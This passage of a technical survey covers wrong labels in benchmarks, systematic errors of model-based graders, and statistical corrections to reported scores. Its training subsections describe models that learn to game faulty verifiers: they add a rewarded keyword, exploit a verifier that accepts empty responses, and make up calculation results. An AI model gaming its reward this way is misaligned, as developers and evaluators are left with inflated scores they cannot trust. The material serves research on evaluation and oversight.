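*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, collects several published error rates and adds an audit of Arabic benchmarks. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audits MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. The table combines their figures with those from the physics audit and the survey by Gupta and Joshi.

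| Benchmark | Rate | What the rate counts | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard test sets | at least 3.3% | wrong labels, on average | *Jais 3* |
| Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU | 6.0% | items removed (935 of 15,675) | *Jais 3* |
| MMLU | 6.49% | questions with errors | *Jais 3* |
| MedCalc test set | 26.6% | labels flagged as likely wrong (279 of 1,047) | *Scalable Stewardship* |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | about 30% | answers that are likely wrong | Ansari and colleagues |
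| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31% | tasks revised (28 of 89) | *Jais 3* |
| CMT-Benchmark, condensed matter physics | 60% | questions repaired or dropped (30 of 50) | Ansari and colleagues |
| A sample of database-query tasks | 62% | annotation errors | Gupta and Joshi |

The rates are not directly comparable, because a repaired question may have had a correct reference answer and only left an assumption unstated. The MedCalc figure comes from a model that reviewed each label five times, and physicians confirmed the errors in all seven cases they reviewed. Still, 3% looks low for difficult specialist benchmarks. If 30% of labels were wrong, the label would be wrong in 89% of disagreements with a verifier that errs 5% of the time.

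### Correcting only the disputed labels

Many evaluators recheck only the labels that a verifier contradicts, which is an efficient way to find errors. In the earlier example, reviewing 770 disagreements finds 285 of the 300 wrong labels. Finding as many by random sampling would take about 9,500 reviews.

The corrected labels are less suitable for measuring the verifier. The next table compares a case in which the errors are independent with one in which the verifier repeats half of the wrong labels. In both cases, 3% of the labels and 5% of the verdicts are wrong, and the reviewers make no mistakes.

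| Out of 10,000 responses | Independent errors | Half of the wrong labels shared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label is wrong | 285 | 150 |
| Only the verifier is wrong | 485 | 350 |
| Both are wrong, so they agree | 15 | 150 |
| Verifier's accuracy by the original labels | 92.3% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy after correcting disputed labels | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 95.0% |

When the verifier's errors are independent of the label errors, the correction brings the estimate close to the truth. When the errors are shared, the estimate happens to be right before the correction and is 1.5 points too high after it. Every label that is still wrong agrees with the verifier. If a second verifier correctly grades the 150 responses with these wrong labels, all 150 are counted as its errors, so comparing the two verifiers on the corrected labels is unfair to the second.

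Medical researchers call rechecking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution." The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). According to the FDA, a perfect check of the disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that researchers typically advise against the method because its estimates are biased.

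The physics audit shows how much the choice of cases can matter. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts. For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, they dropped 86 of 202 questions as flawed, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model went from about 96 correct answers out of 202 to 91 out of 116, so almost all of the increase came from the smaller denominator. The dropped questions may well be flawed, but nobody looked for similar flaws in questions the model had passed. The CMT-Benchmark result is better evidence because the physicists reviewed every question and kept 49 of 50, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

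Automatic searches for wrong labels miss many of them. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several warning signs on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. Each sign caught between two and four of the nine.

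### Checking a sample of the agreements

The FDA's remedy is to also check a random sample of the agreements. In the example with shared errors, 150 of the 9,500 agreements are wrong. A random sample of 400 would contain about six wrong ones, each representing about 24 responses, for an estimate of about 140 errors. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 50 to 310, but even 50 errors would mean that the accuracy estimate of 96.5% is too high. The sample corrects the accuracy estimate, but most of the shared errors stay in the labels.

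Feng and colleagues used this design to test a new grader that consults retrieved facts. Out of 998 answers, they had people label all 167 on which it disagreed with at least one of three other model graders, and 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each randomly drawn answer was counted about 3.6 times to represent the 831. The new grader's average error on correct and incorrect answers was 0.077 with this weighting and 0.146 without it. The dataset's own labels erred mostly by marking correct answers incorrect. About 30% of the answers they marked incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those they marked correct were not.

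*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) samples agreements in a similar way for database queries. Its preregistered audit covers all 73 questions with a suspect reference query, 40 of the 130 on which the checks rejected some answers but raised no suspicion about the reference, and 40 of the 305 on which the checks rejected no answers. Experts see the questions in shuffled order, each with the database structure and the reference query but no sign of which group it belongs to. They must also run each query, because some faults show up only in its results.

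Mixing disputed and undisputed cases keeps annotators from guessing which labels a verifier has challenged. Disputed cases may still need more reviewers. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.85 on the randomly drawn answers but only 0.50 on the disputed ones.

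## Systematic errors of model-based graders

A verifier that makes the same mistake as an incorrect label will repeat it on every response affected by the same fault. Many of a verifier's own errors also follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or response, such as the answer's format or how close a wrong number is to the right one.

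### Why the pattern matters more than the rate

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts every correct response and 10% of all wrong ones. If its errors are random, it accepts about 40 wrong responses from each model, and both score about 64%. Now suppose it instead accepts half of the wrong responses that read as tidy, confident derivations and no other wrong responses. Model A never writes this way when it is wrong, but model B does in 160 of its 400 wrong responses. The verifier accepts 80 of these, still 10% of the 800 wrong responses, but A now scores 60% and B 68%.

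For random errors with a false-accept rate a and a false-reject rate b, a true score s becomes on average

a + (1 − a − b)s

The factor J = 1 − a − b is Youden's index, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Random errors shrink the differences between models but preserve the models' ranking as long as J is positive. With systematic errors, a and b differ from model to model, so the ranking can change.

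Average calibration can hide such a pattern. In this invented example, a verifier gives 1,000 responses a 0.9 probability of being correct.

| Style of response | Responses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 760 | 0.95 |
| Polished | 200 | 140 | 0.70 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

A reliability diagram would place these responses on the diagonal, because it groups them only by probability and the two gaps cancel. For a model that always writes in the polished style, however, only 70% of the answers the verifier scores at 0.9 would be correct. Separate diagrams for each answer form, difficulty level and source model can reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator chooses the relevant feature.

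### Missed equivalent forms

Huang and colleagues measured how often graders that are given the reference answer reject a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label them. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on 1,000 responses (kappa 0.93). On responses from a strong reasoning model, three rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, but they accepted only 86% of the correct responses on average and 78% on one difficult set. On a set of general science questions, the share they accepted fell below 60%.

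They then gave model-based verifiers only the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted.

| Verifier | Precision | Correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.79 | 59% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 78% |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 86% |

The two general models still missed between 41% and 49% of the correct answers in this group, so small language models often fail on the same answer forms that the rules fail on. The two verifiers trained for grading did much better.

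The rule-based checkers wrongly rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve. Such a checker therefore understates the better model's lead. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xu and colleagues of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most of those correct responses had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

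### Fluent wrong answers

Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting wrong responses than by rejecting correct ones. Cai and colleagues (2025) tested two graders on 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. El Mansouri and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a reward model for mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, although the researchers had created the wrong responses artificially.

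The survey also reports that one verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it graded got stronger. These figures come from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), and they concern grading without a reference. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models, each as both generator and verifier, on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier received the problem and the full response, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a verdict.

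Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard problems. To keep the comparison between generators fair, Zhou and colleagues measured specificity only on problems that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, and drew one wrong response per problem from each generator. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. An evaluator who had audited this verifier on Llama's responses would expect it to accept 32% of Qwen3-32B's wrong responses, but it accepted 83%.

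Their case studies suggest this is because a weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, which the verifier can notice. A strong model may instead overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

Wrong labels could account for part of the drop. If a reference answer is wrong, every response that gives the true answer is marked wrong, and strong models give the true answer more often. A verifier that accepts those responses is right, but its measured specificity falls. Keeping only problems that every generator had apparently failed at least once would tend to retain problems with wrong reference answers. Wrong labels probably can't explain the whole drop of 51 percentage points, but they make the 17% figure less certain.

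### Difficult questions

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the problems into four groups by how often the generators solved them. Verifiers accepted fewer correct responses as the problems got harder, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. The rejection rates cited earlier, 49% for the hardest problems and 0.6% for the easiest, come from this study.

Verifiers probably reject correct responses to hard problems because, without a reference answer, they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong. A more capable verifier does not always help. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) levelled off at around 0.65 as verifiers became more capable. On hard reasoning questions in ordinary language, it was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

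A reference answer removes this cause, but the results of Huang and colleagues show that recognising equivalent answers can also be harder on difficult questions.

Question difficulty and generator strength can distort a comparison between models in opposite directions. On a hard benchmark, a verifier without a reference answer rejects some correct answers, which lowers the better model's score more because more of its answers are correct. The verifier also accepts more of the better model's wrong answers, which raises that model's score. The net effect depends on the mix of questions and models, so an error rate from another benchmark does little to predict it.

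### Responses like the grader's own

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied whether verifiers treat their own answers differently, again without a reference. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to science exam questions. Each verifier graded its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

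Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but tended to accept slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the share of a model's accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all its answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, 57 of the 65 accepted answers are correct and the gain is 28 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 57 of 81 are correct and the gain is 10 points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families.

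The effect also appeared across model families. Lu and colleagues converted solutions from 12 models into numerical vectors to measure how similar each pair of models was. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it graded, the more wrong answers it accepted.

A model may accept its own wrong answers because it still can't detect the errors, whoever wrote the text, rather than because it favours its own work. Qwen3 models checked their own work in 96% of their responses and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A model that has already corrected the mistakes it can find leaves only those it can't, so grading its own final answer adds little.

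Self-preference is also easy to overstate, because a strong model often deserves its own vote. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with judges that compare one of their own responses with a rival's. It separates credit the judge did not earn from merit it failed to recognise:

bias = (1 − A) × U − A × (1 − M)

A is the share of pairs in which the judge's own response is better. U is how often the judge prefers its own response when the rival's is better, and M is how often it does so when its own is better. With A = 0.7, U = 0.4 and M = 0.95, the judge chooses its own response in 78.5% of pairs, but the bias is only 0.12 − 0.035 = 0.085. If M were 0.83, the bias would be almost zero, although the judge would still prefer its own response in 40% of the pairs where the rival's is better. The paper therefore uses U, not the overall bias, to measure harmful self-preference.

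Neither study shows how much of this effect remains when the verifier has a reference answer. A reference should reduce it, because the verifier can compare final answers and rely less on how familiar the reasoning looks.

### Why nine graders can amount to two

If graders made independent mistakes, a majority vote among several would correct most of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. On the main dataset, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people, and there was no reference answer to compare with.

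Kohli recorded where each judge disagreed with the label and computed the correlation between every pair of judges. By the same reasoning as for several responses to one question, k judges with an average correlation φ are worth this many independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula never exceeds 1/φ, or about 2.6.

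| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On the main dataset, MNLI, a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. The 22-point difference came mostly from mistakes the judges shared. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

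Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, and multiplying the judges' odds as if they were independent would produce extreme overconfidence. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap. However, Gupta and Joshi mention that a method from Zhao and colleagues, which models the influences the judges share, beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

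Kohli's task probably overstates how strongly errors correlate in answer grading. Kohli chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and counted any departure from the majority as an error. Nine models that share a defensible minority reading therefore appear to make the same mistake. Fewer items are open to interpretation in mathematics with a reference answer. The formula applies there too, but an evaluator would have to measure the correlation on the verifiers and responses being evaluated.

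### Eight responses to one question

A single verifier's errors can also cluster across responses to the same question, as in the earlier example of 45° and π/4. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for this effect in 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The responses were grouped as in GRPO training, which compares each response with the rest of its group.

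The correlation within groups was 0.53, so eight responses carried about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.69 for square roots and intervals, 0.47 for fractions, and close to zero for answers that differed only in a written unit or a percent sign. In the earlier example of an audit with eight responses to each of 200 questions, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.53 would cut the number of effectively independent labels from 516 to about 340.

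These graders were rule-based checkers, so the figure of 0.53 may not hold for model-based verifiers. Xin also calculated it from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, not from independent labels. She acknowledges that some questions are harder than others, which would produce a correlation even if a checker's errors on each question were independent. The figure is therefore better treated as a reason to account for clustering in the data than as a measurement of how strongly one faulty verdict leads to another.

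Adding more verifiers would not remove a correlation between errors that comes from the questions. In training, a verifier that rejects all eight correct responses to a question gives them the same reward, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A single random error among the eight would leave most of those differences intact.

### Training on random errors

When verdicts serve as rewards, random errors shrink the gap in average reward between correct and wrong responses. If a verifier accepts wrong responses with probability *a* and correct ones with probability *a* + *J*, the gap falls from 1 to *J*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes *a* but leaves the gap unchanged. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, *J* is 0.7 and the useful signal is 30% weaker. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which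 changes the exact factor. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues that predicts slower learning when *J* is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

Several experiments support the view that training tolerates a lot of such noise. Lv and colleagues, cited in the survey, reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks. The table gives the best average reward at equal rates of false accepts and false rejects.

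| False accepts and false rejects | J | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% each | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 15% each | 0.7 | 0.899 |
| 30% each | 0.4 | 0.869 |
| 40% each | 0.2 | 0.851 |
| 50% each | 0 | 0.781 |

The small losses down to J = 0.2 are good evidence of tolerance to noise, but they look larger when compared with the last row. At J = 0, a verdict is unrelated to correctness, so the 0.781 must reflect the model's starting ability, other parts of the reward, or chance. Only the gain above 0.781, about 0.12, depends on the quality of the verdicts, and 30% noise removes roughly a quarter of it. All the runs used the same random seed, so differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance.

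Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models and set-ups. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards. In another experiment by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the rewards of whole groups lowered scores by less than two points at rates up to 15%, but reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When they replaced the artificial noise with real model-based verifiers, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. A real verifier's errors did more damage here than most of the artificial noise.

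### Training on errors that a model can exploit

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more common, so a model can learn to produce the features that lead to false accepts. It can't learn to exploit random errors, because they aren't tied to any feature of the response.

Egashira and colleagues isolated this effect with sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly. They added one artificial error pattern at a time to the perfect checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with the altered checker. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

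False accepts did lasting harm. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and progress stopped at a lower level. In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, final accuracy was 64.3% with one keyword and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker. With the first keyword, the model added the word and otherwise reasoned as before. The second led it to write in a different style, in which it made up the results of calculations.

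The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One run collapsed although the checker accepted very few wrong responses at the start. In another comparison, an error pattern that favoured answers on one side of the truth caused a collapse, while a symmetrical pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much reward it gained from it. A feature that earned a false accept only half the time brought too little reward to be worth learning.

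These errors were artificial, and real verifiers may have weaknesses that a model never learns to exploit. Huang and colleagues studied real verifiers by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with rules alone and with their hybrid of rules and a model. Both graders had the reference answer. GPT-4o graded samples of responses during training as an independent check.

| Source of rewards | Best average score | Course of training |
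|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0% | stable |
| Rules plus an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3% | stable |
| Rules plus the same model, fine-tuned for grading | 55.6% | reward and correctness diverged, then collapse |

Fine-tuning improved the 1.5B verifier on fixed data, raising its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct responses it accepted from 49% to 62%. But when the verifier was used to train another model, its rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's grades did not rise with them and fell steeply towards the end of training. Model-based verifiers sometimes accept responses with no content, and the model being trained had learned to exploit this weakness.

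The untrained verifier may not have been safe either, since it also accepted many unsuitable responses in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to find these responses. They recommend verifiers that output a verdict directly, because written reasoning gives a response more opportunities to mislead the verifier. When they trained with one such verifier, xVerify-3B, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades and training did not collapse.

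Model-based verdicts can work well as rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to reward four models for deriving equations, matrices and similar objects, and the models' average benchmark scores rose by 7 to 18 points. But a verifier's accuracy on fixed data is only a rough guide to whether it is suitable for providing rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite results in which verifiers that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also note that xVerify is a far more accurate classifier than Math-Verify, but using it instead of Math-Verify as the source of rewards added only 0.8 points.

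### What the training record cannot show

Huang and colleagues noticed the collapse because they also had GPT-4o's judgments. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that some such outside information is necessary to detect the problem. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so the share of correct responses is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward increases by 60%, but the share of correct responses falls from 0.40 to 0.32.

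The training record contains the questions, responses, verdicts and every internal quantity of the model, but not q. Suppose a verifier gives the same verdicts in two cases, but all the responses it accepts are correct in the first case and some are wrong in the second. Training proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record. A monitoring program that uses only this record therefore cannot tell the cases apart, identify which accepted responses are wrong, or guarantee fewer accepted errors without also rejecting correct responses.

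The proof allows any pattern of correctness consistent with the verdicts. A developer who reads a few responses will often know that some can't be right. This does not contradict the result, because the developer's knowledge of the subject comes from outside the record.

Wrong answers that the grader accepts can also reinforce themselves. They contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training tends to favour them more as they become more common. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. When the starting share was 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

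As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted responses during training to check whether they are correct. They then add a correction to the training update that makes the known errors less likely, after removing any part of it that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Because that growth is unchanged, any probability the accepted errors lose goes to correct responses.

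In one test, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| All accepted responses audited | not given here | 97.2% |
| A quarter of accepted responses audited | not given here | 95.2% |

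The result with partial auditing is encouraging, since the mathematical guarantee requires audits to cover every accepted error. But the test was easy for the method because Moya and colleagues prepared the model to start with about 30% correct responses and 30% accepted errors, there was one obvious kind of error, and the audits were always right. If a verifier also rejects correct responses, the guarantee no longer holds in this form.

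Audits may also have to continue throughout training. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues periodically replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one. Doing this on every tenth step meant that training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models kept producing the feature that had led the faulty checker to accept wrong answers.

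## From verdicts to a reported score

The benchmark score that evaluators report is usually the share of responses the verifier accepted. That share leaves out correct responses that the verifier rejected and includes wrong ones that it accepted. Suppose a verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly. The verifier accepts 180 of those responses and 240 of the other 800, so the reported score is 42% when the true score is 20%. If a second model answers 800 questions correctly, the verifier accepts 720 of those responses and 60 of the other 200, so the reported score is 78% when the true score is 80%. The verifier's errors reduce the gap between the two models from 60 points to 36.

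In general,

observed share = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

which rearranges to

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × accuracy + (1 − specificity)

The factor multiplying accuracy is Youden's index J, which is 0.6 here, so the 60-point gap shrank to 36. For this verifier, false accepts and false rejects cancel only at 75% accuracy. The reported score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it. Grading more responses narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

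High agreement with human labels does little to ensure an accurate score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with 95% of the labels can still shift a model's score by up to 5 percentage points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true accuracies differ by more than 10 points. The paper also describes a case in which the ranking reverses completely. A judge without reference answers grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. Every model it grades correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong because they contradict its own, so the best model gets the lowest score.

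### Undoing the bias

Solving the equation for accuracy gives

accuracy = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two models above, this gives (0.42 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.2 and (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.8. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction works only if J is above zero.

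Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model-graded benchmarks. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from an audit set, which adds uncertainty of its own. Let r be the observed share among n graded responses, s the corrected accuracy, u the sensitivity estimated from m₁ correct responses, and v the specificity estimated from m₀ responses that are not correct. The variance of the corrected accuracy is then approximately

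[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − s)² v(1 − v)/m₀ + s² u(1 − u)/m₁] / J²

The first term comes from the graded responses and the other two from the audit. With 10,000 graded responses, 100 audited responses of each kind and a true accuracy of 20%, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way. The raw share of 42% has a margin of only 1 point, but it is 22 points too high. For their published interval, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each audit count and shift the centre slightly, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

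They tested the method in simulations with the same sensitivity and specificity, 1,000 graded responses and 200 audit labels, at 21 levels of true accuracy. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the raw share almost never contained it, except at a few levels near the point where the errors cancel.

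### Dividing the audit budget

In the example, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because 80% of the responses are wrong and the verifier errs more often on those. It therefore makes sense to audit more wrong responses than correct ones. Lee and colleagues label a small pilot sample, such as ten responses of each kind, and then aim for

m₀ / m₁ = (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − v) / (1 − u)]

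With r = 0.42, the ratio is 2.4, so 200 labels divide into 141 for wrong responses and 59 for correct ones. This lowers the margin from 12.2 to 10.5 points. The rule also gave shorter intervals than an equal split in their simulations.

An equal split is a weak baseline, however. A plain random sample of 200 would contain about 160 wrong and 40 correct responses and give a margin of 10.1 points. The rule does slightly worse here because it is an approximation for verifiers whose sensitivity and specificity are close to 1. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 172 wrong and 28 correct responses, with a margin of 10.0 points.

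An evaluator also can't choose responses by their true grade before labelling them, but can choose them by the verifier's verdict if they weight the labels, as in a stratified audit.

### Correcting three grades at once

With three grades, a single specificity combines wrong and off-task responses, but a verifier may accept wrong responses more often than off-task ones. The share of "not correct" responses that it accepts then depends on the mix of the two. Estimating a full table of error rates from the audit fixes this. In this invented example, each column shows how the verifier grades responses of one true grade.

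| Verdict | Truly correct | Truly wrong | Truly off-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Off-task | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Call this matrix M, the true shares of the three grades t, and the shares of the three verdicts d. Then

d = M t, and so t = M⁻¹ d

If 50% of responses are correct, 30% wrong and 20% off-task, the verifier grades 53% as correct, 34.5% as wrong and 12.5% as off-task. Multiplying these verdict shares by the inverse of M recovers the true shares. With two grades, the same calculation reduces to the Rogan-Gladen correction.

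The solution becomes unstable when two columns are nearly alike. Suppose the verifier graded off-task responses almost like wrong ones, so that the last column read 0.18, 0.72 and 0.10. If one verdict in a hundred moved from "wrong" to "off-task" by chance, the estimated off-task share would rise by 20 points, compared with 2 points under the original table. The estimated share of correct responses would move by less than 1 point in either case, so the instability mainly affects the division between wrong and off-task. An evaluator who needs only accuracy can merge those two grades.

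Rare grades cause a similar problem, because a random audit contains too few of them to estimate their column of the confusion matrix. Lee and colleagues simulated a scale with six grades, 1,000 items and 200 audit labels. One middle grade had 250 items, but the judge assigned that grade to 312. The corrected estimate was 265, with a standard error about five times that of the raw count. They suggest merging rare grades or, if the grades are ordered, assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring ones.

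### Averaging the probabilities

If a verifier gives probabilities, accuracy can also be estimated by averaging its probability of "correct" over all responses. The average equals the true accuracy if that probability is calibrated on the responses being scored. Card and Smith made an early case for calibration in this kind of estimate in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*. The average is also correct without full calibration when the signed gap is zero, since probabilities that are too high in one range can offset those that are too low in another.

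A small calibration error can matter when the grade being counted is rare. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used a classifier to detect 19 values, such as achievement or security, in sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Its raw probabilities had an ECE of only 0.012, but estimating the number of value mentions from their average gave a total 14% too high, because a typical value appears in about 3% of sentences. Platt scaling on labelled documents made the estimated total exact.

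The averaged probabilities understated differences between groups, shrinking those between manifestos and news to 66% of their true size and those between languages to 37%. We can see why with the earlier verifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Suppose an evaluator calibrates it on equal numbers of responses from the two models, whose accuracies are 20% and 80%. In the combined set, 75% of accepted responses and 12.5% of rejected ones are correct, so the verifier's calibrated probabilities are 75% and 12.5%. Averaging them over each model's responses gives 39% for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger one. The overall average is exactly right at 50%, but the gap between the models is 22.5 points, smaller than the 36 points between their raw scores.

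The probabilities are calibrated for the two models combined but not for either one alone. Adjusting them to each model's own share of correct responses would restore the 60-point gap, provided the verifier's error rates are the same for both.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the verifier's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator labels a random sample of the responses, then calculates

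accuracy = share correct in the audit + λ × (share accepted in the rest − share accepted in the audit)

Plain PPI sets λ to 1. Suppose 22% of the audited responses are correct, and the verifier accepts 44% of the audited responses but only 42% of the unaudited ones. The audit sample probably contains slightly too many correct responses, so PPI lowers the estimate from 22% to 20%. Setting λ to 0 would use the labels alone. PPI++, a refinement, chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate.

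PPI works with any pattern of verifier errors, provided the audited responses represent the ones being scored. If the audit set came from an easier benchmark where half the responses are correct, the verifier would accept 60% of it. The verifier accepts 42% of responses on the harder benchmark, so plain PPI would estimate accuracy there as 50 + 42 − 60 = 32%, when it is actually 20%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 20%, because it assumes only that sensitivity and specificity are the same on both benchmarks. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Their assumption can also fail, because a verifier's error rates often change with the questions and models it grades.

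When the audit is a random sample of the responses being scored, PPI has the lower variance. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this for every imperfect verifier with a positive J. They also prove that, with two grades and large samples, no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance than PPI++. The table applies their formulas to 10,000 verdicts and 200 random labels. Each entry gives the average estimate and its 95% margin in percentage points.

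| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7, true accuracy 20% | Both 0.95, true accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
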